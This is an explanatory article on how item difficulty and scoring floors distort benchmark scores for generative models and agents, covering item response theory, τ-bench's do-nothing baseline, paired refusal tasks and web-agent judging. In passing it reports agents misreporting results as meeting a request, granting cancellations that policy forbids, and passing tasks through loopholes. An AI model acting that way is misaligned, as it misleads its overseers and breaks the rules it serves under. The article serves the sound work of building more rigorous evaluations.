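# Separating success on easy items from general competence in the evaluation of generative models

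## How the difficulty of test items enters a score

A benchmark for generative models is a fixed set of prompts or tasks with rules for scoring the model's output, which may be text, images, video or, when the model runs as an agent with tools, a sequence of actions. Each prompt or task, together with its scoring rule, is an item. The main result is usually the success rate, the share of items that the model passes, which depends on both the model's capability and the difficulty of the items. Psychometrics, the study of measurement in psychology and education, has long dealt with the same problem in human examinations. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) applies psychometric methods to AI. It begins by distinguishing scoring from measuring. Anyone can compute an accuracy figure, but it measures a capability only if there is good reason to think that the capability produced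 it.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 prompts, 80 easy and 20 hard. Model A passes 95% of the easy prompts and 10% of the hard ones, while Model B passes 90% and 40%. Their overall scores are nearly the same, 78% for A and 80% for B. If the benchmark had 20 easy prompts and 80 hard ones, A would score 27% and B would score 50%.

| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | Score, 80 easy and 20 hard | Score, 20 easy and 80 hard |
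|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 10% | 78 | 27 |
| Model B | 90% | 40% | 80 | 50 |

The two right-hand columns score the same models on different mixes of easy and hard prompts. If w is the share of easy prompts, B leads by 30 − 35w points, so the lead vanishes when about 86% of the prompts are easy. With 90 easy prompts and 10 hard ones, A leads 86.5 to 85. The title of *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) summarizes the general point that a benchmark is a particular distribution of difficulties and a score is an average over it. Whether 78 fairly summarizes model A depends on the target distribution, which is the mix of difficulties that the claim about the model is supposed to cover.

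### Three meanings of "easy"

The example treats "easy" as a plain property of a prompt. In practice the word covers three different situations.

Some items are easy because a system can pass them without any relevant skill. For example, an airline's customer-service agent may receive a refund request that the rules forbid. If the scoring rule only checks that the booking database is unchanged at the end, a program that does nothing passes. The agent benchmark τ-bench contains tasks of this kind. *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark for video generators, measures whether subjects and backgrounds stay consistent from frame to frame and whether motion is smooth. Huang, He and colleagues note that a completely static video can score well on such measures, so they added a separate measure of how much moves, the "dynamic degree". *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues,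 2026), a benchmark for models that predict what a robot will see, addresses the same problem by weighting its smoothness measure by the amount of motion. A success rate means little without the benchmark's floor, which is the score that a policy with no relevant skill obtains.

Other items require skill, but nearly every current system has enough to solve them. In *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark of 58 tasks for tool-using agents, 24 models attempted each task three times. On two of the easiest tasks, 84.7% of attempts succeeded, and 21 of the 24 models passed at least once. On the hardest task, 12.5% of attempts succeeded. Agent benchmarks can have very few easy items. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) counts a task as solved only if a model succeeds in all three runs. By that measure, 2% of its 750 tasks were solved by all 24 models, and 31% were solved by none.

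Among video measures, motion smoothness is close to its ceiling. In *WorldJen*, Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026) ran VBench on the output of six generators for 50 prompts, and all six scored between 0.969 and 0.987 for smoothness. Nor do the small differences follow human preference, because human judges placed the top-scoring generator fifth. Inbasekar and colleagues have an interest in the comparison, since they offer WorldJen as an alternative to VBench. VBench also stretches the raw scores before combining them, which widens the gap between the highest and lowest to about 0.06. Even so, smoothness does little to distinguish these six generators.

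Finally, an item may be easy for one system and hard for another that is just as capable overall. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer-use tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 put 78% of its budget into code, programming interfaces and file operations. It did very well on tasks with structured interfaces and worse on those where a constraint became visible only on the screen during the work. This finding rests on one run per model, and *OSWorld 2.0* treats it as description rather than proof of cause. In *ClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of 153 everyday online tasks, the leading model also changes with the category. Sonnet 4.6 leads four of the eight categories, GLM-5 leads work tasks and Haiku 4.5 leads development tasks. The dynamic degree scores in the WorldJen comparison suggest a similar pattern for video generators. LTX-2 scored a perfect 1.00 and Veo 3.1 Fast scored 0.88, although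 human judges ranked Veo first and LTX-2 fourth.

*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,348 language models on 5,761 reasoning questions from BIG-Bench Hard. Two models with 70 billion parameters scored 64.97% and 64.85%, a difference of seven questions, yet one was better at putting adjectives in order and the other at logical deduction. Two variants of Mistral 7B correctly answered 109 and 113 of 250 questions about humorous misspellings of names. One did better by about 30 percentage points when the correct option was A, and the other by about 35 points when it was C. Understanding the joke is therefore unlikely to be what made those questions easy for either variant.

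### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that predict success on an item from the ability of the system and the properties of the item. The simplest is the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. Write θ for a system's ability and b for an item's difficulty. Then

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The chance of success depends only on θ − b, the difference between ability and difficulty, so the zero point of the scale is a convention. The unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds, and each increase of one logit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one logit above difficulty, 88% at two logits and 98% at four, and falls to 27% when ability is one logit below.

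To fit the model, an evaluator records each system's result on each item, then computes the abilities and difficulties that make the observed pattern of passes most probable. An item's estimated difficulty can therefore differ from its failure rate. If only strong systems attempted an item and half of them failed, its estimated difficulty is higher than if weak systems had failed it at the same rate.

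If the Rasch model holds and every system takes the same items, the total number of passes contains all the information in the data about a system's ability. Truong and Koyejo prove this and conclude that evaluators should test whether the Rasch model fits before they trust a plain average. Under the model, a more able system also has a better chance of passing every item, easy or hard, so changing the mix of items can widen or narrow the expected gap between two systems but cannot reverse it.

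Models A and B in the opening example break this rule, since A is ahead on easy prompts and B on hard ones. The gap between results on easy and hard prompts is 5.1 logits for A and 2.6 for B, but the Rasch model requires the same gap for both, so no pair of ability values can reproduce the table. So when changing the weight of hard items reverses a ranking by more than chance would explain, the items differ in something besides difficulty.

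The two-parameter model adds discrimination, written a, which sets how sharply success rises with ability:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With a = 2, a system one logit above the item's difficulty passes 88% of the time and a system one logit below passes 12%. With a = 0.5 the figures are 62% and 38%, so the item barely separates the two. A plain total loses information under this model, because a pass on a high-a item is better evidence than a pass on a low-a item. But the two-parameter model still orders systems the same way on every item, so it cannot reproduce A and B either. Luo and colleagues address this by adding a term for how well each system suits each item.

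A three-parameter model adds a guessing parameter c, the chance that a system with very low ability passes anyway:

P(pass) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

For a question with four options, the guessing parameter c is about 0.25, so a system whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. Agent tasks rarely offer options to guess among, but if a program that does nothing can pass a task, its c is near 1. A model fitted without c treats such a task as a very easy item, and the analyst can't tell from the fit that passing it takes no skill.

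Specialists disagree about what to do with test items that do not fit the statistical model used for scoring. Followers of Rasch remove them because they believe these items measure something else, while others keep them and choose a more flexible statistical model. The choice matters for generative models because the misfitting items may be exactly those on which systems differ in kind.

### How much an item reveals

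An item is most useful for estimating ability when its outcome is most uncertain. In the Rasch model, an item's information is p(1 − p), where p is the system's chance of passing it. Information peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. It falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9 and to 0.0196, about a thirteenth of the maximum, at p = 0.98. An item that the system passes 2% of the time provides the same amount of information as one it passes 98% of the time.

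Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. A hundred items that a system passes half the time give a standard error of 0.2 logits. A hundred items that it passes 98% of the time give 0.71 logits, and it would take nearly 1,300 such items to match the precision of the first hundred. The same items might suit a weaker system, since p depends on the system being tested.

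An item that every system passes shows only that its difficulty is below the ability of all of them. For this reason, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), an analysis of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, leaves out items on which the models do not vary. Removing these and unanswered items reduced the set from 5,255 items to 5,067. Removing them makes sense for comparing models, but the discarded items can still be useful for other purposes.

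### Differential item functioning

An item shows differential item functioning, or DIF, when two groups of test-takers with equal ability have different chances of passing it. The item in effect has a different difficulty for each group, rather than a single difficulty for everyone. If the two difficulties differ by one logit, systems of equal ability could pass the item 50% of the time in one group and 27% in the other. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) places DIF under the broader requirement of measurement invariance, which means that a test should measure the same thing in the same way in every group.

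DIF can be judged only between models of equal ability, so a raw difference between groups does not establish it. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that a model should refuse, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) reports a mean pass rate of 0.776 for 48 closed models and 0.507 for 33 models with mostly open weights. The closed models might simply refuse more reliably on all kinds of requests. A test for DIF would match the models on overall ability and then calculate whether particular requests still favoured one group. Even a positive result would not prove that an item is unfair. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) notes that large DIF shows that families of language models perform differently on an item, but not why, or whether the item is at fault. A coding item that favours models with more training in an obscure language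 may be a good item if the benchmark is supposed to cover that language.

Differential item functioning (DIF) concerns groups, so the contrast between models A and B is related to it but not an instance of it. Both make a single score harder to interpret. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), the professional standards for educational testing call for evidence about a test's internal structure whenever a total score is interpreted as a summary of ability. Obtaining that evidence requires the results for individual items, which many benchmark reports omit.

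### What a score is meant to support

People use benchmark scores to support at least three kinds of claims: that a system can do a certain thing at all, that it does typical work reliably, and that its limit lies at a certain point. A set of items that is good for testing one of these claims can be unsuitable for testing another.

A few successes are enough to show that a system can do something at all, provided that the floor, the success rate of a system without the skill, is close to zero. The items can be few and of any difficulty. For this purpose, evaluators often allow several attempts and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *TiViBench* (2025), a test of visual reasoning in video generators, reports both pass@1 and pass@5. If attempts are independent, a generator that succeeds 20% of the time has a pass@5 of 67%. But repeated attempts also raise the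 floor. A generator without the skill that passes an item by luck 5% of the time has a pass@5 of 23%.

To support a claim about reliable performance in typical work, a test set needs items in the same proportions as that work. It should include easy items, even those that add almost nothing to an estimate of ability. A system that completes 98% of routine tasks has a 36% chance of completing 50 independent ones without a failure, while a system that completes 99.8% has a 90% chance. Telling these two systems apart takes many attempts at easy items, and the score should be the share of tasks that a system passes every time. On RideWay's hardest task, a quarter of the 24 models succeeded at least once in three attempts, but only one succeeded in all three.

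Spreading items evenly over the range of difficulty does not produce a typical mix either. *Evaluation of Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2024) used GPT-4 to grade prompts by how much motion they call for, from nearly still to extremely fast, and found that earlier prompt sets were heavily skewed towards little motion. Its own 800 prompts are split equally among the five grades. This set covers fast motion much better, but its average score describes ordinary use only if people request extremely fast scenes as often as nearly still ones.

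To locate a system's limit, an evaluator needs items that the system passes about half the time and harder ones that it mostly fails. Routine items add almost no information about that limit. But among the hard items, a broken one produces the same results as one that is too difficult for every system. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines 125 command-line tasks that no agent had honestly passed. Only 78 were valid unsolved tasks. In 14 the reference solution was broken, in 8 problems with the computing infrastructure interfered, 4 could be passed only by exploiting a loophole, and the remaining 21 lacked adequate evidence that a solution existed. Errors on that scale would change the opening example. If 8 of its 20 hard prompts were impossible to pass, model B's eight successes would be 67% of the valid prompts, instead of the 40% shown in the table.

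## τ-bench: tasks passed by an agent that does nothing

The refund task in the previous section comes from τ-bench (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, *τ-bench*, 2024), which tests customer-service agents on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. Its developers work at Sierra, a company that builds such agents. In each task, a language model plays a customer and talks to the agent under test. The agent has a policy document containing the airline's or retailer's rules, and tools for reading and changing a database of customers, orders or reservations.

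When the conversation ends, a program computes the reward as the product of two factors, each either 0 or 1:

reward = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the database is identical to the one the correct actions would have produced. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of text the task requires. In one retail task, the agent passes if returning a water bottle is the only change to the database and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64", the savings the customer asked about. Yao and colleagues wrote the customers' instructions so that the rules allow only one final database, so a simple comparison can replace a human judge. They acknowledge that a reward of 1 may not be sufficient for success. For example, an agent could process a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the rules but produces the right database.

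In the refund task, a good agent looks up the reservation, finds that the ticket is non-refundable and refuses the refund. The correct final database is therefore the same as the original, and the task requires no particular text. Both factors are 1 from the start, so an agent that does nothing passes.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much two agents with no relevant skill could score in this way. The first does nothing, and the second outputs all the data it can reach. The table compares their results with those Yao and colleagues reported for GPT-4o.

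| Agent | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 6.0% |
| Outputs all the data | 40% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o with tools | about 35% | about 61% |

The second agent scores slightly higher because some tasks require a text as short as "4", and the program accepts it anywhere in the agent's messages. On the airline tasks, an agent that does nothing scores higher than GPT-4o.

Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. GPT-4o's retail score falls from about 61% for one attempt to about 25% for eight. An agent that does nothing behaves the same way every time, so this baseline score is the same for any k.

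In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) later fed an empty run to τ-bench's released scoring code and found that it passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%. The 6.0% that Zhu and colleagues report corresponds to about seven tasks, so the retail floor is small by either count. Both groups say the empty run passes these tasks because they require neither a change to the database nor any text. Neither group explains the difference of about two tasks, though the task files may have changed between the two tests.

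### Later versions

The successor, τ²-bench, appears to have kept the rule that lets an idle agent pass some tasks. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses 50 of its airline cases, copies the published reward exactly. To pass, the agent must leave the final database correct and communicate every required fact. A language model also judges whether the agent followed the policy, but its verdict doesn't affect the score. An idle agent therefore still passes when a request should be refused and there are no facts to communicate.

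Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a version for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, has a different rule for airline tasks, which adds goals written in ordinary language and uses a model to grade whether the agent met them. Whether this stops an idle agent from passing depends on how the goals are worded. Such an agent meets the goal "do not cancel the reservation" but not "explain why the ticket is non-refundable".

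Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* corrects expected actions, removes ambiguities and tightens the evaluation criteria in the older domains. Its announcement does not mention do-nothing agents or give a new score for them, so it does not show that the problem is fixed. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have faults such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies, and the group now uses a subset without those tasks for its main results. This clean-up would not remove well-written refusal tasks, which have none of these faults.

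### Correcting a score for the floor

A common correction rescales a score so that the floor becomes zero and a perfect score stays at one:

corrected score = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

With a floor of 38%, a raw score of 50% becomes 0.12 / 0.62, or about 19%. With the 40% floor set by the agent that outputs everything, the same raw score becomes about 17%. The correction subtracts and divides by the same numbers for every agent, so it doesn't change their ranking.

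The formula assumes that a real agent passes every item that an idle one passes. Let f be the share of floor items, q an agent's success rate on them and s its success rate on the rest. The raw score is fq + (1 − f)s, and setting q = 1 and solving for s gives the corrected score. If the agent fails some floor items, the corrected score underestimates s. For an agent with a raw score of 50%, s is 19% if it passes every floor item, but 50% if it passes half of them.

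Results for real agents show that the assumption can fail badly. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 language models on the 50 airline tasks. DeepSeek R1 passed five (10%), so it must have failed at least 14 of the 19 that an idle agent passes. The formula gives it a corrected score of −45%. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 27 (54%). Its corrected score is 26%, or 8 of the 31 tasks that an idle agent fails, which assumes that it passed the other 19. If it failed all 19, it passed 27 of the 31, or 87%. Results for individual tasks would show where its pass rate on the 31 lies between 26% and 87%.

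Agents fail refusal tasks by taking actions they should not. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested Qwen3-235B in 100 conversations on τ²-bench's airline tasks and found wrongful actions in 54 of them. In 35, the only error was an extra change to the database. The booking software does not check the airline's cancellation rules, so an agent that gives in to a customer can make a cancellation the rules forbid. Some low scores may also come from the faulty answer keys, since an agent that correctly changes a booking fails if the key wrongly lists no change.

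The three-parameter model in the previous section cannot describe such an item, because in that model the chance of success only rises with ability. Here an agent that cannot operate the tools passes. A more capable agent fails if it cancels whatever customers ask it to, and one that also applies the rules passes.

The formula is safer when a system that lacks the skill falls back on an uninformative answer. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a benchmark in which agents label large datasets, uses the same kind of correction. Depending on the task, it replaces missing predictions with empty text, a random label or a confidence of 0.5. It then measures how much of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score each agent closes. An agent on τ-bench that doesn't know the rules has no such fallback and may well issue the refund.

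### Refusal as a skill

An evaluator could instead delete the floor items, but this would remove the tasks in which the agent only has to refuse. Refusing correctly is a skill that an airline needs, and the 54 conversations with wrongful actions suggest that agents do not have it reliably. Some of the other tasks also involve refusal. In one example from Yao and colleagues, an agent must refuse to change a basic economy ticket but may cancel it, because the customer bought it less than 24 hours earlier, and book a new one.

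Two hypothetical agents each pass 60% of the 31 airline tasks that a do-nothing agent fails. One also passes 90% of the 19 refusal tasks, while the other grants every request and passes none of them. Their raw scores are 71% and 37%. Deleting the refusal tasks gives both agents 60%, so the scores no longer show that the second agent grants refunds it should refuse.

A better remedy is to keep each task that calls for a refusal and pair it with a nearly identical request that the agent must carry out. Suppose a customer wants to cancel a basic economy ticket, which the rules allow only within 24 hours of booking. In one version, the customer booked 30 hours ago and the agent must leave the database unchanged, while in the other, the customer booked 20 hours ago and the agent must cancel the ticket. The customer uses the same words in both versions, which run as separate conversations, and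 the agent gets credit only if it passes both.

| Hypothetical agent | Raw score | Refusals deleted | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Grants every request | 37% | 60% | 0% |
| Careful | 71% | 60% | 54% |

The last column assumes the careful agent passes 90% of refusals and 60% of their counterparts, and that the two results are independent. Under pairing, the idle agent fails because it never carries out a request, and the compliant agent fails because it never refuses one. The agent that outputs everything also fails, since printing the data does not cancel a ticket.

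Pairing tasks makes an agent less likely to pass by guessing, but it can still happen. If an agent ignores the booking time, grants requests at random with probability g and carries out cancellations perfectly, it passes a pair with probability g(1 − g), which is at most 25%. Requiring the agent to pass the pair in two independent runs reduces the maximum to about 6%.

This method requires evaluators to write a second version of every refusal task and check that it, too, has only one correct outcome. Nineteen pairs take 38 conversations but give only 19 results, so a score of 54% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. A pair score also mixes two abilities. An agent that passes 90% of refusals and 30% of their counterparts scores 27%, and so does an agent with those rates reversed. Evaluators should therefore report the pass rate for each half as well as the pair score.

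*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 75 healthcare tasks for AI agents, uses a related method. An agent can guess correctly on a balanced yes-or-no question half the time, so Liu and colleagues put several questions into one task and require every answer to be correct. With five such questions, the chance of guessing them all is about 3%. Bundling would help τ-bench only if each bundle included a request that the agent should grant, because an idle agent would pass five tasks that call for refusal as easily as one.

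Another option is to check how the agent reached its answer. *GroundEval* (2026), a scoring method for agents that work with stored records, gives credit for correctly answering that something does not exist only if the log contains a search for it. In one case, an agent answered that an employee had not created a certain page, but the agent had not searched the relevant records. Two language models acting as judges scored the answer 0.90 and 0.85, while GroundEval scored it zero.

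On τ-bench, checking the log would mean crediting a refusal only if the agent had looked up the reservation. This requires no new tasks, and an agent that does nothing would no longer pass. But an agent that looks up every reservation and then always refuses would still pass, and only the paired request would expose it. Log checks and paired tasks could also be used together, since checking the log can reveal that an agent that seemed careful never looked up the reservation.

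### What the Agentic Benchmark Checklist requires

Zhu and colleagues built their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of requirements for developers and users of agent benchmarks. The checklist is based on the conditions that an agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the capability being tested, and that an attempt should be scored as a success if and only if the agent completed the task.

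Several requirements concern agents without skill:

- Where scoring looks for a required text, listing every possible answer should not earn a pass, and the text should be too complex to guess.
- Where scoring compares final states, the correct state should be complex enough that trivial changes do not produce it.
- Developers should investigate odd results in pilot runs. For example, an agent that succeeds only on difficult tasks may have found a shortcut.
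- The benchmark report should include the results of trivial agents.

τ-bench fails the requirements on listing answers, guessing, trivial states and reporting. It nevertheless passes the check for implementation faults, on the grounds that Zhu and colleagues found no vulnerabilities. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, fails that same check because a do-nothing agent passes 4.4% of its tasks, partly because its automatic judge accepts empty replies. The checklist's ratings are thus not entirely consistent, and the measured floors are more informative than the ratings.

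Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, met the requirement to report a trivial agent's score, using results from a search engine. The requirement doesn't limit how high that score can be, so the developers of τ-bench could meet it by publishing the do-nothing agent's 38% beside the leaderboard. The requirement on final states is stricter. A refusal task can hardly satisfy it alone, because the correct final state is the same as the initial one, but it can if it is paired with a task that requires a specific change.

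Some newer benchmarks include such tests from the start. *BIABench* (2026), a test of biological image analysis, scores an empty folder and a report that describes a complete analysis but contains no results. Both receive an outcome score of zero on every task. *CogArena* (2026), in which agents take part in psychology experiments, ran a script that presses random valid keys ten times on each task, then tightened, replaced or dropped four measures that the script had passed too easily. Neither an empty folder nor random keys would reveal the weakness of an agent that grants every request, so developers need to choose trivial agents that match the shortcuts their own scoring allows.

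### Dropping categories that every agent passes

HealthAgentBench also has a rule for tasks that need skill but no longer distinguish between agents. Before adding a task, Liu and colleagues run several leading agents on it and inspect their work for shortcuts and ambiguities. They then discard any category in which every agent passes every task. A task that all agents pass can stay if its category is kept. In the final suite of nine categories, six agents scored between 32.0% and 57.3%.

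This rule would not have removed τ-bench's floor items, since many real agents fail them. It does save money, because tasks that every agent passes add to the cost of a run without helping to rank the agents. One run of the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, through the 75 remaining tasks costs about $354. The rule is also milder than deleting every task that all agents pass, because it keeps some easy tasks within the harder categories.

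The drawback is that the score no longer describes healthcare work as a whole. Suppose the developers had discarded three categories containing 25 tasks, all passed by every agent. With those tasks included, Opus 5.5 would score 68% instead of 57%, and the weakest agent 49% instead of 32%. Both sets of figures are correct, but the 57% measures performance only on work that leading agents still find difficult. A hospital deciding what to delegate would also want to know about the discarded categories.

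Whether the rule removes a category depends on which agents take part and on luck. Adding one weaker agent could prevent a category's removal. If six agents try ten tasks once each and every attempt has a 98% chance of success, all 60 attempts succeed only about 30% of the time. At 99.8%, they all succeed about 89% of the time. The rule is therefore most likely to remove the categories in which agents are most reliable, and developers would not notice if a later or cheaper model failed at such work. They could avoid this by keeping the removed categories as a separate set, running it on each new model and reporting its score next to the main one.

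## WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web: web agents on easy and hard tasks

A web agent is a model that operates a browser to carry out a request, such as finding a hotel or comparing two cars. WebVoyager, which He and colleagues released in 2024, became the most widely used test of such agents on live websites. It has 643 tasks on 15 sites. By early 2025, the developers of Browser Use, an open-source agent, had reported a success rate of 89%, and OpenAI had reported 87% for its agent Operator. Unlike τ-bench, WebVoyager has no tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, but many of its tasks require little more than a web search.

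Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web, a new benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people judged every run. Operator passed 61% of the tasks. SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, passed 30.7%, and only Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 did better. The other three agents, including Browser Use at 30%, scored between 28% and 30%. With 300 tasks, the standard error is almost 3 percentage points, so the order of the four weakest agents may be due to chance.

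### Why the scores fell

To measure how many tasks a shortcut can solve, Xue and colleagues built an agent that sends one query to Google, opens a result and looks for the answer there, without operating the website itself. It passed 51% of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited all 643 WebVoyager tasks and concluded that about 15% hardly need a web agent. One is to find the men's 100-metre world record, which a language model may have learned in training.

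Shortcuts explain only part of the fall. With a floor of 51%, the correction from the previous section lowers Browser Use's 89% to no less than about 78%. So either the remaining WebVoyager tasks were also easy for Browser Use, or the reported 89% was too high. The test conditions also differed, since Xue and colleagues told their six agents not to use Google Search.

The evidence on the number of websites is weaker because no experiment varied it alone. Akkil and colleagues found that Operator's success rate ranged from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com. On a benchmark with 15 equally weighted sites, replacing a site like Apple's with one like Booking.com would lower the score by more than 4 points. With 136 sites, the same change would lower it by about half a point. A score based on a small set of sites therefore depends heavily on which sites the developers chose, and their choice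 could raise or lower it.

Lenient scoring certainly contributed. WebVoyager's automatic judge is a language model that is given the screenshots and the agent's final answer, and agents sometimes misreport what they found. Asked for Nissan and Honda cars near Kentwood, Michigan, Browser Use listed cars in Wisconsin and California as if they met the request. Xue and colleagues found that this judge, running on GPT-4o, matched human judgments on only 73.9% of runs, largely because it accepted such answers as true.

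According to Akkil and colleagues, Browser Use's developers also checked verdicts by hand, but only for runs that their judge had marked as failed or unknown, so the check could raise the score but not lower it. The developers also removed 55 tasks as impossible, although many were merely difficult. Counting all 55 as failures would lower Browser Use's score from 89% to 81%.

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) rescored runs by two models on both benchmarks with one stricter judge, their Universal Verifier. This makes it possible to separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the tasks.

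| Model | Judge | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Each benchmark's own | 90.6% | 62.0% | 28.6 |
| GPT-5 | Universal Verifier | 71.0% | 48.6% | 22.4 |
| Fara-7B | Each benchmark's own | 74.6% | 32.2% | 42.4 |
| Fara-7B | Universal Verifier | 37.9% | 15.8% | 22.1 |

When the Universal Verifier judges both benchmarks, GPT-5 and Microsoft's small agent Fara-7B each score about 22 points lower on Online-Mind2Web than on WebVoyager. That part of the gap comes from the tasks and websites. The benchmarks' original judges also differ, which adds another 6 points to the gap for GPT-5 and 20 for Fara-7B. The absolute scores are less certain than the gaps, because the Universal Verifier rejects about three in ten runs that people accept.

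Akkil and colleagues also tested Operator on a revised WebVoyager with human judges. It passed 68.6% of tasks, compared with the 87% that OpenAI reported on the original. The revision keeps the 15 categories of website but replaces some easy tasks with harder ones, and it counts a task as failed if the agent finishes on a different site. Most of the team works at Emergence AI, which develops a competing agent. Even so, the 18-point drop equals most of the 26-point gap between Operator's scores on WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, and it occurred without any increase in the number of sites.

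### Counting steps to measure difficulty

Xue and colleagues divide their tasks by the number of steps a human annotator needed. Tasks of up to 5 steps are easy, those of 6 to 10 are medium, and those of 11 or more are hard. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a tracker of published scores, lists results by difficulty band for five of the six agents. For Operator, the sixth, Xue and colleagues give the easy score, and they also give the six agents' average drop from each band to the next. Operator's medium and hard scores can be calculated from these figures and the other five agents' results.

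| Agent | Easy (83 tasks) | Medium (143) | Hard (74) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 49% | 27% | 7% | 28% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 57% | 20% | 15% | 29% |
| Browser Use | 55% | 27% | 8% | 30% |
| SeeAct | 60% | 25% | 8% | 31% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 90% | 49% | 32% | 56% |
| Operator | 83% | about 58% | about 43% | 61% |

A benchmark of easy tasks alone would have placed Claude Computer Use 3.7 above Operator, though by only six tasks out of 83. Operator's overall lead comes from the longer tasks.

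Step count has the advantage, as a measure of difficulty, that it doesn't depend on which agents are tested, because the annotators fix it before any agent attempts the task. Success rates also fell from easy to medium to hard tasks for all six agents and for the search agent, which passed about 50% of easy tasks, 18% of medium ones and 3% of hard ones.

But length alone does not explain how much harder the longer tasks are. Suppose typical tasks in the three bands take 4, 8 and 13 steps, and an agent completes every step with the same probability. Claude Computer Use 3.7 passed 90% of easy tasks, which implies a 97.5% chance of completing each step. At that rate it would pass 82% of medium tasks and 72% of hard ones, but it passed 49% and 32%. The longer tasks probably contain harder steps or more conditions that must all hold. The action limits may also have mattered, since Xue and colleagues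 stopped the open-source agents after 25 actions and Claude Computer Use 3.7 after 50.

Some steps are much harder for agents than others. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) built 65 artificial websites to score each kind of interaction separately. Ten small open-weight agents succeeded on average at 12.4% of the interactions that involved dragging or gestures, compared with 38.0% for the next-hardest kind. An action that takes a person one step, such as moving a slider, may therefore still be too hard for an agent. Operator had trouble with similar controls on Online-Mind2Web, where mistakes in filtering and sorting made up 58% of its errors. For example, when asked for used cars from 2004 to 2012, it set the range to 2001 to 2012.

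Difficulty also varies from model to model. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) reports five runs of each of five models on 381 tasks from WebArena, the benchmark of simulated websites mentioned in the previous section. Only 14 tasks counted as easy, meaning that every model passed them in every run, and a task that was easy for one model was rarely easy for another. This definition is strict, since one weak model can remove many tasks from the easy group. Still, a count of human steps cannot capture differences between models. It can sort tasks into broad groups, but it is a poor guide to how hard a particular task is for a particular agent. Human working time, covered in a later section, is an alternative that also reflects how long each step takes.

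### How WebJudge works

People need a long time to review 300 runs, so Xue and colleagues also built an automatic judge called WebJudge. It works in three stages:

1. A language model reads the task and lists its key points, such as a location and a minimum rating.
2. It describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. Screenshots rated 3 or higher go on to the next stage.
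3. It reads the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, then returns success or failure.

Selecting screenshots keeps evidence from the middle of a run without overloading the model. WebJudge also does not use the agent's final answer, which removes the source of many false passes on WebVoyager. Its rules on filters are strict. If a task asks for prices from $25 to $200, an agent that filters for $0 to $200 fails.

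With OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model, WebJudge's verdicts matched human verdicts on 85.7% of runs, and the success rates it produced differed from the human ones by 3.8 percentage points on average. A judge that marked every run as a failure would still match human verdicts on 69% of SeeAct's runs, because SeeAct failed that many.

### False passes count most on hard tasks

A judge can make two kinds of error. Let f be the share of failed runs that it passes, m the share of successful runs that it fails, and t the agent's true success rate. Then

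measured success = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f

When t is low, most runs are failures, so false passes can outnumber real ones. If f and m are the same for easy and hard tasks, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by 1 − f − m, so both kinds of error shrink the measured gap.

SeeAct's success rate was 30.0% when judged by WebJudge and 30.7% when judged by people, and the two agreed on 85.3% of runs. These figures imply that f was about 10% and m about 25%. Rosset and colleagues found a much higher rate of false passes in 106 runs by Fara-7B on Online-Mind2Web. In those runs, f was 40% for WebJudge and 60% for WebVoyager's judge, while m was 12% for both. The next table applies each set of error rates to SeeAct's results.

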